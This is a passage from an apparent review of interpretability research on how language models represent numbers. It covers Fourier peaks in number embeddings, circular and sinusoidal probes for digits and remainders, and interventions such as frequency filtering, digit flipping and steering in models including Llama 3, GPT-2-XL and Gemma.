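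The comparison isn't perfectly controlled. The LSTM has 232 million parameters, compared with 320 million for the Transformer. Fu and colleagues also trained the LSTM with AdamW, whereas the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet results in the table come from models trained with Muon, a newer optimizer. Neither difference is likely to explain the results, because the number embeddings have the same dimension in all three models, and the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet still reach 72% and 70% for the last digit when trained with AdamW.

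The raw counts are a real-world example similar to the one-dimensional construction. Each number is represented by a single value, its count, so a linear classifier can only divide the line into intervals. Round numbers are more common than their neighbours, which helps to produce different class means and peaks in the spectrum. But counts also vary widely within a class, since 10 is far more common in text than 990, and this variation is much larger than the differences between the means.

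### What follows for claims based on spectra

Fu and colleagues call peaks a "weak diagnostic", and the evidence supports them. The spectra of GPT-2-XL, Mamba, GloVe and the other systems in their survey show that mean embeddings differ between remainder classes. This doesn't establish that a linear probe could read the last digit of a number it has not seen, because the LSTM's spectrum looks much the same. The overlap score of Štefánik and colleagues has the same weakness, since it compares only which frequencies are strong. For several of the large released models, separate evidence from probes shows that the remainders are separable.

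A failed linear probe does not prove that the remainders are missing. In the interleaved construction with 25 numbers and B = 4.5, every number has its own value, so a nonlinear function could recover all the remainders, and a model's layers are nonlinear. Ravfogel and colleagues give an example with four clusters at the corners of a square, where opposite corners share a label. No straight line separates the two labels, but a classifier that first identifies the corner recovers them perfectly. In a similar test on real embeddings of short biographies, they removed the information that a linear probe could use to predict gender, and classifiers with only four to eight output classes still recovered gender almost completely. Linearly separable remainders are a stronger property than a spectral peak, but a model without them may still have the information in a form that its later layers can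 use.

Small networks trained on modular arithmetic, where sums wrap around at a fixed number, give another reason for caution. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) tracks one such network, with 113 number tokens, before it could solve new problems, while it could, and after it lost that ability late in training. The strongest frequencies in its embeddings were the same at all three stages. Only the height of the peaks changed, from about 0.07 in normalised power to 0.22 and then to 0.02. Peak height rose and fell with performance in this network, but the LSTM's tall peak at period 10 shows that a taller peak doesn't imply better performance when comparing different models.

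## Probes that read digits, remainders and whole numbers

A spectrum can't show whether a simple procedure could recover a digit from a number's vector, so researchers fit such procedures, called probes, to find out. They have tried to recover single digits, remainders and whole numbers. How well a probe works depends on which of these it is meant to recover and on what shape it assumes the vectors form.

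### One circle for each digit

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B the positive numbers up to 2,000, one at a time and with no other text. They recorded the hidden state h at each number's last token after every layer. For each layer and each digit position they then fitted a matrix P, with two rows and one column per dimension of h, to minimise

Σ ‖P·h − circle(t)‖², summed over the training numbers.

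Here t is the digit and circle(t) = [cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10)], a point on the unit circle. The ten digits lie 36° apart. To read a digit from a new hidden state, one computes the point P·h, measures its angle θ from 0° to 360°, and takes

digit = θ · 10 / 360°,

rounded to the nearest whole number, with 10 counting as 0. For another base b, b replaces 10 in both formulas.

The number 375 has three digits and so needs three circles:

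| Digit | Value | Angle | Target point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 3 | 108° | (−0.31, 0.95) |
| Tens | 7 | 252° | (−0.31, −0.95) |
| Units | 5 | 180° | (−1, 0) |

If the tens probe returns the point (−0.25, −0.90), the angle is about 254.5°, which converts to 7.07 and rounds to 7. The point's distance from the centre does not affect the digit, which stays correct as long as the angle is off by less than 18°.

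Levy and Geva fitted the probes on 1,800 randomly chosen numbers and tested them on the other 200. The units digit is the most demanding part of the test. If 375 is a test number, the probe could get the 3 and the 7 from the neighbouring numbers 374 and 376, but to get the 5 it needs a feature that 375 shares with other numbers ending in 5, such as 365 and 1,205.

A number counts as correct only if every digit is correct. The averages in this table leave out the first few layers:

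| Base | Llama 3 8B, average | Llama 3 8B, best layer | Mistral 7B, average | Mistral 7B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 24% | 13% | 28% |
| 5 | 67% | 84% | 72% | 98% |
| 7 | 8% | 10% | 5% | 8% |
| 9 | 7% | 11% | 8% | 23% |
| 10 | 91% | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| 12 | 6% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| 2,000 (whole value on one circle) | under 1% | 2% | under 1% | 3% |

In both models, probes score far higher in base 10 than in other bases, although the models split numbers into tokens differently. In Mistral, the last token of 375 is just 5, so the 3 and the 7 must have come from earlier positions through attention. The probe reads all 200 test numbers correctly at the best layer, so this transfer is complete by that layer.

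Reading numbers in base 2,000 fails because it requires too much precision. Neighbouring numbers on that circle are 0.18° apart, so an error of more than 0.09° gives the wrong number. A typical error of 3° would make almost every reading wrong, but it would rarely change a digit on a ten-step circle. Levy and Geva suggest that models would come to store digits because digits are more robust to errors. With 1% noise, a stored value of 120 could become 121, but a 1% error in a digit is too small to change it.

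### Digit circles and pure waves

The circle for the units digit and a wave of period 10 are the same thing. Both turn by 36° each time the number goes up by one. For the other digits the two descriptions differ. The tens digit stays at 7 from 370 to 379, so its circle stands still for ten numbers and then jumps by 36°. A pure wave of period 100 turns by 3.6° with every unit:

| Number | Circle for the tens digit | Wave of period 100 | Circle for the units digit | Wave of period 10 |
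|---|---|---|---|---|
| 370 | 252° | 252° | 0° | 0° |
| 375 | 252° | 270° | 180° | 180° |
| 379 | 252° | 284.4° | 324° | 324° |
| 380 | 288° | 288° | 0° | 0° |

A Fourier spectrum can hardly distinguish a circle that encodes the tens digit from one that encodes the number modulo 100. The tens-digit circle has 96.8% of its power at period 100, and most of the rest at periods 11.1 and 9.1.

A circular probe can also mislead, because it can recover the tens digit from a hidden state in which nothing moves in steps. Suppose the state contained a clean wave of period 100 and no stepped circle. Least squares would rotate the wave back by 16.2°, the average distance it travels within a run of ten. After that correction, 375 lies at 253.8° and decodes to 7.05, 379 to 7.45 and 380 to 7.55. Rounding then gives the correct tens digit for every number.

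The stepped circle and the wave differ in their margin for error. On the stepped circle, every number is 18° from the nearest point where its tens digit would be misread. On the wave, numbers ending in 9 or 0 are only 1.8° from such a point, so a little noise would produce wrong tens digits mainly at numbers like 379 and 380. A breakdown of errors by last digit would show this pattern, but whole-number accuracy doesn't.

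### What the score for base 5 means

Levy and Geva remark that base 5 does relatively well but don't explain why. Part of the reason is that 5 divides 10, so the last base-5 digit of a number, which is its remainder after division by 5, follows from its last decimal digit. That can't be the whole reason, because the probe also has to get the other base-5 digits right, and these can change when only the last decimal digit does. For example, 374 is 2444 in base 5, and 375 is 3000.

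If a number's decimal tens digit is t and its units digit is u, its second base-5 digit from the right is the remainder of 2t + ⌊u/5⌋ after division by 5. For 375, the sum is 14 + 1 = 15, so the digit is 0.

Suppose a hidden state were a sum of three parts, one for each decimal digit. Because P is linear, it could only add a term that depends on t to one that depends on u. The value of t narrows the answer to two neighbouring points on the circle, and u determines which is correct. But the direction of the step from one point to the other depends on t, and these steps cancel out over all values of t. The probe can therefore do no better than point halfway between the two candidates, which gives the right digit about half the time.

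Both models do much better than that, averaging 67% and 72% across all digits. Their hidden states must therefore contain components that depend jointly on the tens and units digits. A pure wave of period 25 is one example, because it changes with every unit and can't be split into a part for the tens and a part for the units. The base-5 result is evidence against the simplest reading of the base-10 result, that the models represent a number only as three separate circles, one for each decimal digit.

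Base 2 also divides 10, but a number close to 2,000 has eleven binary digits. If errors were independent, 85% accuracy on each digit would give only about 17% accuracy on the whole number. The low score for base 2 is therefore weaker evidence of missing information than it looks.

### Evidence for the circular shape

A circular probe can succeed even if the model doesn't arrange the digits in a circle. If each of the ten digits had its own unrelated direction in the hidden state, a linear map could still send them to evenly spaced points on a circle. Plots that don't use digit labels to choose the directions are better evidence of how the model arranges the digits. Levy and Geva averaged Llama's hidden states after layer 5 over all numbers with the same tens digit and projected the ten averages onto the two directions in which they vary most. The averages fell in a circular pattern. However,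 averaging removes any movement within a run of ten numbers, so the plot supports a circle but doesn't show whether the hidden states move around it in steps.

The probes also work to some extent on numbers written as words. Levy and Geva applied the probes they had fitted on digits to Llama 3 8B's hidden states for "zero" to "fifty". The probes did best at the 14th layer, where they got 35 of the 51 words right (68.6%). The spelling of "twenty-two" doesn't resemble "22", so the two forms must share part of their representation at that layer. The 68.6% is somewhat inflated because it comes from the best of many layers, and these words test only the tens and units circles.

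Circles also appear in results that a model has computed. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave three-digit additions to Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes numbers one digit at a time. They probed the hidden state at the equals sign, just before the model writes the hundreds digit of the sum. Of 800 problems they used 70% for fitting and 30% for testing. They tried to predict the digit that the model was about to write with four probes:

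| Probe | How it picks a digit | Accuracy in the last layers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | position along one line | low in every layer |
| Circular | angle in a plane | about 92% |
| Logistic regression | highest of ten linear scores | about 92% |
| MLP | highest of ten scores from a small network | about 92% |

The circular probe has two weight vectors and does as well as logistic regression with ten, so two dimensions, but not one, are enough to tell the digits apart in this setting. In word problems that Gemma solved step by step, the circular probe levelled off at around 85%, compared with 92% for logistic regression and the MLP, so some of the information lies outside the plane the probe found. Part of the gap may arise because Sun and colleagues fitted the probe by penalising the numerical difference between the predicted and true digits. An output of 9.8 for a true 0 therefore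 counts as a large error, although the two are neighbours on the circle. Levy and Geva avoid this by comparing points instead of digits.

### Reading the whole number from one line

Before the circular probes, the usual approach was to look for a number's size along a single direction. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, fitted

log₂ x ≈ w·h + b

to hidden states from Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, Meta's 2023 model family. The weights w and the constant b come from ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. The numbers x came from 9,000 addition questions, 1,000 for each length from two to ten digits.

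Predictions correlated very strongly with the true logarithms in every layer, but fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number. Even a prediction that close usually leaves the last digit unknown. For 375, it could be anything from 372 to 378.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds because the numbers span nine orders of magnitude. Guessing the average logarithm for each number's digit count would already give a correlation of about 0.995. Zhu and colleagues found that predictions from the first layer of Llama 2 7B depended mostly on digit count. As a control, they had the probe predict a random number with as many digits as the real one. It did worse, so the hidden states do contain information about size beyond the number of digits.

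Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network brought no clear improvement. Zhu and colleagues took this as evidence that the models encode values linearly, or nearly so. But their network also predicted only log₂ x, and small errors in that prediction still hide the last digits. A probe that picks each digit from ten options, like Levy and Geva's, can recover a number exactly without estimating its size to within a fraction of a percent.

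### Sinusoidal probes

Kadlčík and colleagues argued that the representations were accurate but earlier probes had the wrong form. They worked with embeddings, and the token 42 has only one. An ordinary classifier with one class per number therefore can't learn to recognize 42 without training on the same vector it will be tested on.

Their sinusoidal probe gets around this by describing every number in advance. A fixed table S assigns to each whole number i a list s(i) of sines and cosines of i at preset frequencies. For an embedding x, the probe computes a score for each i from 0 to 999,

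score(i) = (W_out · s(i)) · (W_in · x),

and chooses the number with the highest score. W_in compresses the embedding to 100 dimensions, and W_out maps the waves into the same 100-dimensional space. Both are learned. Even if the probe has never seen the embedding of 42, it can compute s(42), and W_out then predicts where the compressed embedding of 42 should lie.

Kadlčík and colleagues divided the 1,000 numbers into 20 parts and tested on each part in turn, so every test used 50 numbers that the probe had not seen. During fitting the probe chose only among training numbers, but in the test it had to choose among all 1,000, where guessing is right 0.1% of the time. Accuracy was nearly perfect for most of the Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models. In Llama 3 1B, the probe misread only four numbers: 0, 4, 977 and 999. (OLMo 2 32B, with its irregular embeddings, was the exception.)

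Two controls support the result, and accuracy fell to 0 in both. The first replaced the embeddings with random vectors. The second kept the real embeddings but assigned them to the numbers in random order, so that the vector of 42 might stand for 617. The shuffled set contains exactly the same vectors, so the probe's success depends on how the embeddings change along the number line.

They also tried three other probes:

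| Probe | Description of each number | Form of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | its value | one estimate, rounded |
| Log-linear | its logarithm | one estimate, converted back and rounded |
| Binary | its binary digits | highest of 1,000 scores |
| Sinusoidal | sines and cosines | highest of 1,000 scores |

The sinusoidal probe was consistently the most accurate. However, it differs from the two regressions in several ways besides its use of sinusoids, including that it reads 100 directions while each regression reads one. The binary probe has the same design as the sinusoidal probe, but binary digits give it only ten columns to represent 1,000 numbers.

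A closer comparison would be a table of decimal digits, with 30 columns that mark which of the ten digits stands in the hundreds, tens and units places. It could describe an unseen number just as well, because 42 shares its 4 with 47 and its 2 with 92. Kadlčík and colleagues didn't include such a table. Their experiment shows that waves describe the embeddings much better than a straight line or binary digits do, but not whether waves also describe them better than decimal digits do.

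### From embeddings to running text

Štefánik and colleagues saw a weakness in this design. W_out can mix the waves in S freely, and a mixture of enough waves can take almost any shape. They tied each of the probe's internal dimensions to a single wave instead:

score(i) = Σ a_k · sin(φ_k + f_k · i) · (W_in · x)_k, summed over the dimensions k.

The probe learns each wave's amplitude a_k, phase φ_k and frequency f_k. A penalty on the amplitudes pushes it to use few waves. The frequencies start at evenly spaced values corresponding to periods of 8 or longer. Fitting can change them, but high accuracy alone doesn't show that the probe relies on periods 2 or 5.

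This probe was applied to hidden states after each layer of six models, for numbers in ordinary text from eight datasets of recipes, dated documents, mathematical problems and medical codes. The test numbers were not among those used to train the probe. Both sinusoidal probes exceeded 90% accuracy in most cases, with weak results mostly in the first and last layers.

The layers in between use much the same representation. A probe fitted on one layer of Llama 3.2 1B also worked on most others, again except the first and last. A hidden state is a running total that each layer only adds to, so some consistency between layers is expected. When Štefánik and colleagues examined the parts of a layer separately, they found that this running total was the main source of the consistency.

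Probes they fitted on templated arithmetic worked on other templated arithmetic but did poorly on ordinary text, whereas probes fitted on ordinary text worked on both. This limits what one can conclude from Levy and Geva's probes, which were given only isolated numbers. Sun and colleagues' error-detection probes carried over from bare additions to word problems with about 85% accuracy, but Gemma was instructed to write each step as an equation in a fixed format, so the two settings were still similar.

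### Numbers that span several tokens

Llama 3 splits 123456 into the tokens 123 and 456. Štefánik and colleagues tested whether the hidden state at 456 also encodes the 123. They inserted numbers of two to six tokens into news text and fitted a sinusoidal probe for each earlier token. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the second-to-last token with 99% accuracy. Accuracy fell quickly for numbers longer than three tokens (about a billion and above) and was close to zero for the token five positions before the last.

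TunedLens, a general-purpose tool, learns to translate a hidden state into the scores that the model would eventually give each possible next token. It recovered number pieces from up to two tokens back only about half the time, and pieces further back appeared to be unrecoverable. The sinusoidal probe recovered far more from the same hidden states, so when a probe fails, the information may still be present in a form that the probe can't read.

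Fu and colleagues ran a related test on numbers up to 999,999, using a linear probe to read the remainder at the last token in a middle layer. For Llama 3.2 1B, Cohen's kappa was 98.1% for the last digit, 96.3% for the last two digits and 88.4% for the last three. GPT-2 scored 98.1% or higher on all three. They describe this as harder than the test on embeddings, because the last token alone doesn't determine the number.

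The last token alone often determines these remainders, though. It always includes the last digit, which determines the remainders for 2, 5 and 10. In Llama 3, the last token of a six-digit number has three digits, which also determine the remainders for 100 and 1,000. Nine out of ten numbers below a million have six digits, so if the numbers were sampled evenly, most of the Llama test would require no information from earlier tokens. Štefánik and colleagues recovered the preceding piece, which is better evidence that the models combine tokens.

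### Remainders in eight released models

Whether the spectral peaks of released models come with separable remainders is a question about embeddings, and Fu and colleagues tested it on eight models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters. They used the linear probe described earlier. The table gives Cohen's kappa in percent:

| Model | 2 | 5 | 10 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
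| GPT-2 (124M) | 99.4 | 98.5 | 99.9 | 64.5 | 36.9 | −3.5 | −9.4 | −6.9 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 32.0 | −10.4 | −12.8 | −8.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 100.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 95.7 | 29.9 | 34.3 | −7.1 | −2.9 |
| Mamba 2.8B | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 96.8 | 49.5 | 99.4 | 5.7 | 30.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 98.8 | 53.6 | 73.7 | −10.1 | −1.1 |
| Falcon-Mamba 7B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 84.0 | 41.4 | 48.5 | −8.1 | 3.3 |
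| Llama 3 8B | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 82.0 | 54.5 | 99.8 | −10.2 | 10.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | 100.0 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 98.4 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 84.4 | 92.0 |

Probes read remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from every model's number embeddings, including Mamba's. The LSTM from the previous section, which had tall Fourier peaks but digits that probes could not read, is therefore not typical of released language models.

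The remainders for 4 and 8 are harder. They depend on the last two and last three digits respectively, and a linear probe can't compute them from separate digits. For instance, a number with tens digit t and units digit u has the same remainder for 4 as 2t + u, so the effect of the units digit depends on the tens digit, much as in base 5. The fairly high scores for 4 again indicate components that depend on several digits jointly.

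A number's remainder when divided by 3, 7 or 9 depends on all its digits, not just the last few. Most models are at chance for 7 and 9. DeepSeek-V3 scores 84.4% for 7 and 92.0% for 9, which correspond to accuracies of about 87% and 93%. Fu and colleagues suggest that these remainders become readable in larger or newer models. But scores don't consistently rise with size, since Mamba 2.8B scores 99.4% for 3 and the larger Falcon-Mamba 7B scores only 48.5%. DeepSeek-V3 is the only model in the table with more than 8 billion parameters, and it differs from the others in training data and design, so the cause of its high scores is unknown.

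A linear probe fails to read remainders modulo 7 from Llama 3.2 1B's number embeddings, scoring −7.1%, even though the embeddings contain that information. The sinusoidal probe identifies nearly all of the 1,000 numbers exactly, and each number determines its remainder.

### What a successful probe leaves open

A probe may read information that the model doesn't use to produce its answer. Zhu and colleagues found that the first number in an addition question remained readable at every later position in the prompt. They then ran Mistral 7B on a question with a different first number and copied hidden states from that run into the original one. Copying early-layer states at the number's own tokens changed the answer a great deal. Copying states at ordinary words had almost no effect, although the value was readable there too. The exception was the last token, where copying late-layer states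 affected the answer.

The experiment by Zhu and colleagues also distinguishes what a probe can read at a digit from what the model uses. At the 7 in 5678, a probe can read the partial number 567. When they replaced the layer 8 hidden state at that position with one from a run on 9999, the sum changed as if the number had become 5698. Only the tens digit changed, although the replacement also contained the partial number 999.

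Sun and colleagues found a similar gap at the output. Gemma wrote a wrong hundreds digit in about half of their additions, yet probes recovered the correct one more than 90% of the time. The probes don't seem to have done the addition themselves, because the digits of both operands were already readable at layer 5, with accuracies between 88% and 100%, while the correct sum became readable only in later layers. Sun and colleagues conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result that the model doesn't fully turn into output.

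Success with one probe does not rule out other descriptions of the same vectors. In Mistral 7B, Zhu and colleagues read a number's approximate size along a line, while Levy and Geva read its exact digits from circles. Levy and Geva acknowledge that a model may contain several redundant representations of a number. To find out which one a model calculates with, researchers must change one and observe the answer, as Levy and Geva did by flipping single digits inside Llama 3 8B.

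## Error patterns and interventions: do models use these components?

The earliest hints about which representation a model calculates with came from its wrong answers. Zhou and colleagues gave addition problems to several models released between 2021 and 2023 and measured how far off the wrong answers were. If errors had no pattern, about 10% of them would be multiples of 10. The actual share was 73% for Microsoft's Phi-2, 87% for Google's PaLM 2, 93% for GPT-J and 100% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. These are shares of the errors, so a model that is nearly always right can reach 100% with only a few mistakes.

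Levy and Geva made the task harder by asking Llama 3 8B to add four to eight numbers at once. About 80% of the wrong answers differed from the correct one in a single digit, often not the units digit. For example, 132 + 238 + 324 + 139 is 833, and models are more likely to answer 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

Levy and Geva also asked the model which of two numbers is larger, using pairs such as 121 and 171 that differ in one digit. It chose wrongly for 6% of the pairs that differed in the units digit, 3% of those that differed in the tens and 8% of those that differed in the hundreds. If the model compared noisy positions on a number line, pairs that differ in the hundreds should be the easiest, but they had the most errors.

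Errors that are multiples of 10, such as 833 instead of 823, are evidence against the idea that a language model stores only a number's approximate size. They fit periodic components well, because waves of period 2, 5 and 10 have the same value at 823 and 833. If the model represents those waves accurately but not the waves with longer periods, its errors will be multiples of 10.

But column addition without waves produces the same errors. In the example, the units add up to 23, so the correct carry to the tens is 2, and carrying 1 instead gives exactly 823. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, while every other digit also depends on carries, so most procedures that work digit by digit get the last digit right more often. To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to change something inside the model.

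### Filtering waves out of GPT-2-XL

Zhou and colleagues examined the outputs of individual modules in their GPT-2-XL, which they fine-tuned to add two numbers, each up to 260. The model multiplies its final hidden state by a matrix called the output embedding, which gives every number from 0 to 520 a score as a possible answer. Multiplying a single module's output by the same matrix shows which answers that module scores higher. For "Put together 15 and 93", whose answer is 108, the MLP in layer 33 gave higher scores to even numbers, and the attention module in layer 40 gave higher scores to numbers that end in 8 or 3.

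Long and short waves complement each other in these scores. A wave of period 520 that peaks at 108 is only 0.007% lower at 109, so it can't reliably separate the two. A wave of period 2 separates them completely but doesn't distinguish 108 from 110. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the period-520 wave in the layers' outputs, the model's answers clustered around the correct one but were exactly right less than 4% of the time. With only the period-2 wave, its answers were correctly even or odd 99.59% of the time.

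The main experiment used a filter that replaces a module's output with the closest vector whose scores contain none of the chosen waves. The cutoff between low and high frequency was component 50, which has period 10.4. "High frequency" therefore includes periods 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, and "low frequency" includes all periods longer than 10.4.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
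|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.74% | – | – |
| Low frequency | 5.94% | 99.12% | 35.89% |
| High frequency | 27.08% | 78.36% | 98.10% |

Removing low frequencies from the MLPs caused errors of amounts such as 10, 50 or 100, but the model still got the last digit right. Removing high frequencies from attention caused only errors smaller than 6. Zhou and colleagues conclude that MLPs mainly approximate the size of the answer and attention mainly determines its last digit.

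The roles of attention and the MLPs overlap. Removing high frequencies lowers accuracy by 21 points when only attention is filtered, 2 points when only the MLPs are, and 73 points when both are. The MLPs must therefore carry much of the same information as attention, and partly compensate when only attention is filtered.

The small errors are also weaker evidence for periods 2, 5 and 10 than they seem. Suppose a model's scores had a spike at 108, with no preference for any period. A spike contains all frequencies equally, so removing those above the cut would blur it, leaving 109 with 94% of the score of 108. A little noise would then cause small errors in this model too.

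Removing low frequencies is more informative, because a spike at the correct answer would keep about 81% of its height and still stand far above every other number's score. GPT-2-XL's accuracy instead fell to 5.94%, and the last digits stayed correct when low frequencies were removed only from the MLPs. Its remaining scores must therefore be similar for numbers that are 10 apart, as expected from waves of period 2, 5 and 10.

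The filter acts on layer outputs, so the model still looks up the original embedding vectors for 15 and 93. The experiment shows that this fine-tuned model builds its answers from periodic components, but it does not show that the model gets those components from periodic ones in the embeddings.

### Flipping one digit in Llama 3 8B

The filter removes 211 high-frequency components at once. Levy and Geva changed just one digit, using the circular probes they had fitted to Llama 3 8B. On a circle with ten steps, the opposite point is five steps away, so reversing a hidden state along the two directions of the tens probe should turn 375 into 325.

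They tried this on prompts of the form "x + 0 =", for every x from 0 to 999, and changed the hidden state of x at layer 3. An answer counted as exact if the chosen digit moved by 5 and the others stayed the same. They also counted answers that were "close", which roughly means within one step of the flipped digit. The last column gives the approximate chance that a random number from 0 to 999 would be that close:

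| Digit flipped | Exact | Close | Random number close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | 15% | 47% | 20% |
| Tens | 10% | 50% | 2% |
| Units | 15% | 50% | 0.3% |

A random number would be exactly right 0.1% of the time. Levy and Geva also tried to move the hidden state to the target number along a single line, which worked in less than 1% of cases. The circles clearly affect the answer. The results for units and tens are much more impressive than the result for hundreds, although the figures are similar.

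Still, at least 85% of the flips failed to give the exact result, even though Levy and Geva had scaled up the reversed component by a factor of 19. They used the largest factor they found at which the model still answered with a number, reasoning that a stronger signal in the circles could outweigh any other representations of the number. They suggest that some information may have moved to later positions before layer 3.

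Periodic components offer another reason for near misses in the units digit. Turning 375 into 370 makes an odd number even, but flipping the circle for the units digit doesn't change a separate wave of period 2. That wave would still favour odd answers, such as 369 and 371. This can't be the whole explanation, because exact success was lower still for the tens digit, where a change of 5 doesn't affect whether the number is odd or even.

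### Repairing four embeddings

Only one of the interventions covered here changes the embedding table. Kadlčík and colleagues found four numbers in Llama 3 1B that their sinusoidal probe decoded incorrectly (0, 4, 977 and 999). They kept the probe fixed and adjusted those four embeddings by gradient descent until they fitted the pattern the probe had found in the others. On problems that involve one of the four numbers, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% for addition and from 8.5% to 7.7% for multiplication.

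Kadlčík and colleagues call the scale of this experiment "anecdotal". They also didn't compare their method with another way of making the four vectors more like their neighbours, such as averaging, so the gain may not depend on sinusoids.

Their analysis of ordinary errors gives mixed support to the idea that badly placed embeddings cause mistakes. The addition task used numbers from 1 to 499, so 4 was the only misread number that could appear. It occurs in 0.4% of these problems but in 4.61% of the ones Llama 3 1B got wrong. In subtraction, where numbers went up to 999, about 0.6% of problems contain 4, 977 or 999, but only 0.39% of the errors do.

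### Steering towards the right answer

Štefánik and colleagues intervened later in the calculation, at the point where a model has to produce a result. For each layer they fitted a sinusoidal probe that predicts the correct answer from the hidden state. They then started from random vectors and optimised one for each number y from 0 to 999, so that the probe would read it as y. When a model was about to give a wrong answer, they mixed its hidden state h with the vector e(y) for the correct one:

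new state = α · h + (1 − α) · e(y).

Depending on the layer, this corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and up to 42% of division errors. These are best cases because the reported results use the most successful value of α for each layer, operation and probe.

Štefánik and colleagues present this as evidence that a model's accuracy depends on how sinusoidal its representation is. But the intervention both makes the hidden state fit the sinusoidal pattern better and supplies the correct answer, which the researchers already know. Any vector that later layers can decode as 56 should help a model that is about to get 7 × 8 wrong, whether or not the vector has sinusoidal components.

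The comparison between probes doesn't separate these effects, because both probes used for steering are sinusoidal. One control would be the average hidden state over other problems with the same answer, which carries the answer without assuming a sinusoidal form. Another would be to make the hidden state more sinusoidal while keeping the model's own wrong answer. If periodicity itself improves accuracy, some of those answers should become correct.

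More narrowly, the experiment does establish that if the added vectors can change a model's answer, later layers must respond to at least some of the directions the probe uses. This is because the vectors began as noise and the optimisation shaped them only through the probe.

### The helix account

Kantamneni and Tegmark compared periodic components with other descriptions of the same size. They approximated GPT-J's hidden state for a number by a helix, which combines a straight line with waves of period 2, 5, 10 and 100, and put this approximation in place of the real state during addition. The helix raised the score of the correct answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for the real state, 6.13 for the nine main directions of variation and 3.09 for a nine-term polynomial. A helix fitted to numbers in shuffled order had no effect. This is good evidence that GPT-J uses periodic components to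 add, although the nine main directions did better than the helix on three of the five other tasks they tried.

### Waves and neurons in Llama 3.1 8B

More recent work has tested individual periods. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" They found that the model first computes 6 + 8 = 14 and later converts 14 to February. When they copied the relevant part of the hidden state from this question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14.

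Feucht and colleagues fitted probes for the sine and cosine of the sum on plain addition problems and reliably recovered periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. They then used these probes to change the sum in the other tasks. For "four months after March", the sum is 3 + 4 = 7. Setting each wave to the angle it would have for 6 should make the model answer June instead of July, and across targets the answers did shift in the intended direction. Because the researchers chose the target number instead of using the correct answer, this avoids the main problem with Štefánik and colleagues' steering experiment. However, as in Levy and Geva's experiment, the waves had to be much stronger than normal, here by a factor of 10. Feucht and colleagues take this as a sign that these waves alone may not determine the answer.

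They also identified 28 neurons in the layer 18 MLP, about 0.2% of its neurons, that contribute strongly to the part of the hidden state that controls the sum. They selected the neurons for that contribution, not for periodic behaviour. Yet each neuron's activity rose and fell with the sum at one of the six periods, and its output pointed along the directions the probes had found for that period.

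Setting these 28 neurons to zero reduced addition accuracy from 95% to 24%. Setting all the other neurons in that MLP to zero reduced it only to 86%, and most of the extra errors came from problems where both numbers were large. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with long periods.

The most specific result involves two neurons with period 2, one active for odd sums and the other for even sums. Setting only these two to zero made the model give less probability to the correct month and more to neighbouring months of the wrong parity. One would expect this error from losing a wave of period 2, and it is hard to explain if the wave is an unused by-product. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not carry over to other models.

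### Visible waves with little effect in Gemma 4

A comparison by Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Readout*, supports that caution. They looked for a small set of directions in the hidden state along which swapping the values between two problems also swaps the answers. They then ranked the directions by how closely each aligns with periodic components and tested the 11 most aligned separately.

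| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Directions in the full set | 16 | 22 |
| Share of the full effect from the 11 most aligned | about 84% | about 23% |
| Share from the remaining directions alone | little | about 7% |
| Average alignment of the 11 (squared cosine) | 13.1% | 2.6% |
| Success when steering with waves directly | 52% | about 5%, near chance |

Google's Gemma 4 12B has periodic structure. By layer 38 of 48, its hidden states for different results lie on a clear circle according to their last digit. But changing these periodic components has almost no effect on the answer, even though a plot of the circle would suggest that the model calculates with them. Juan and colleagues found the same result when they varied the layer and position of the intervention, so a poor choice of location doesn't explain the lack of effect.

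The 84% for Llama also needs careful interpretation, because even the "most aligned" directions had an average squared cosine of only 13.1%, so most of each direction lies outside the periodic components. Steering with the waves themselves succeeded in 52% of cases and measures their effect more directly.

The way the models write numbers may account for part of the difference. Llama 3.1 writes a result such as 52 as one token, so it has to determine both digits in one step. Gemma 4 writes one digit at a time, and at the position that Juan and colleagues changed, its next token is only the 5. The two models also differ in size, training data and design, so this comparison alone can't show whether the tokenizer is responsible.

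## Pretraining experiments: where the periodic structure comes from

Released models differ in too many ways for comparisons between them to reveal what produces periodic number embeddings, so Fu and colleagues trained their own and changed one factor at a time.

Their baseline is the 320-million-parameter Transformer from the comparison with the LSTM. It uses the Llama 3 tokenizer and trains for one pass over about 9.4 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. Its embeddings are tied, meaning the model uses the same table to look up the vector for each input token and to score each token as a possible next one.

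A linear probe on the baseline can recover a number's last digit (κ = 85.4%) and whether it is even or odd (96.1%). It can partly recover the remainders after division by 5 (63.5%) and by 4 (34.9%), but those for 3, 7 and 9 stay near chance.

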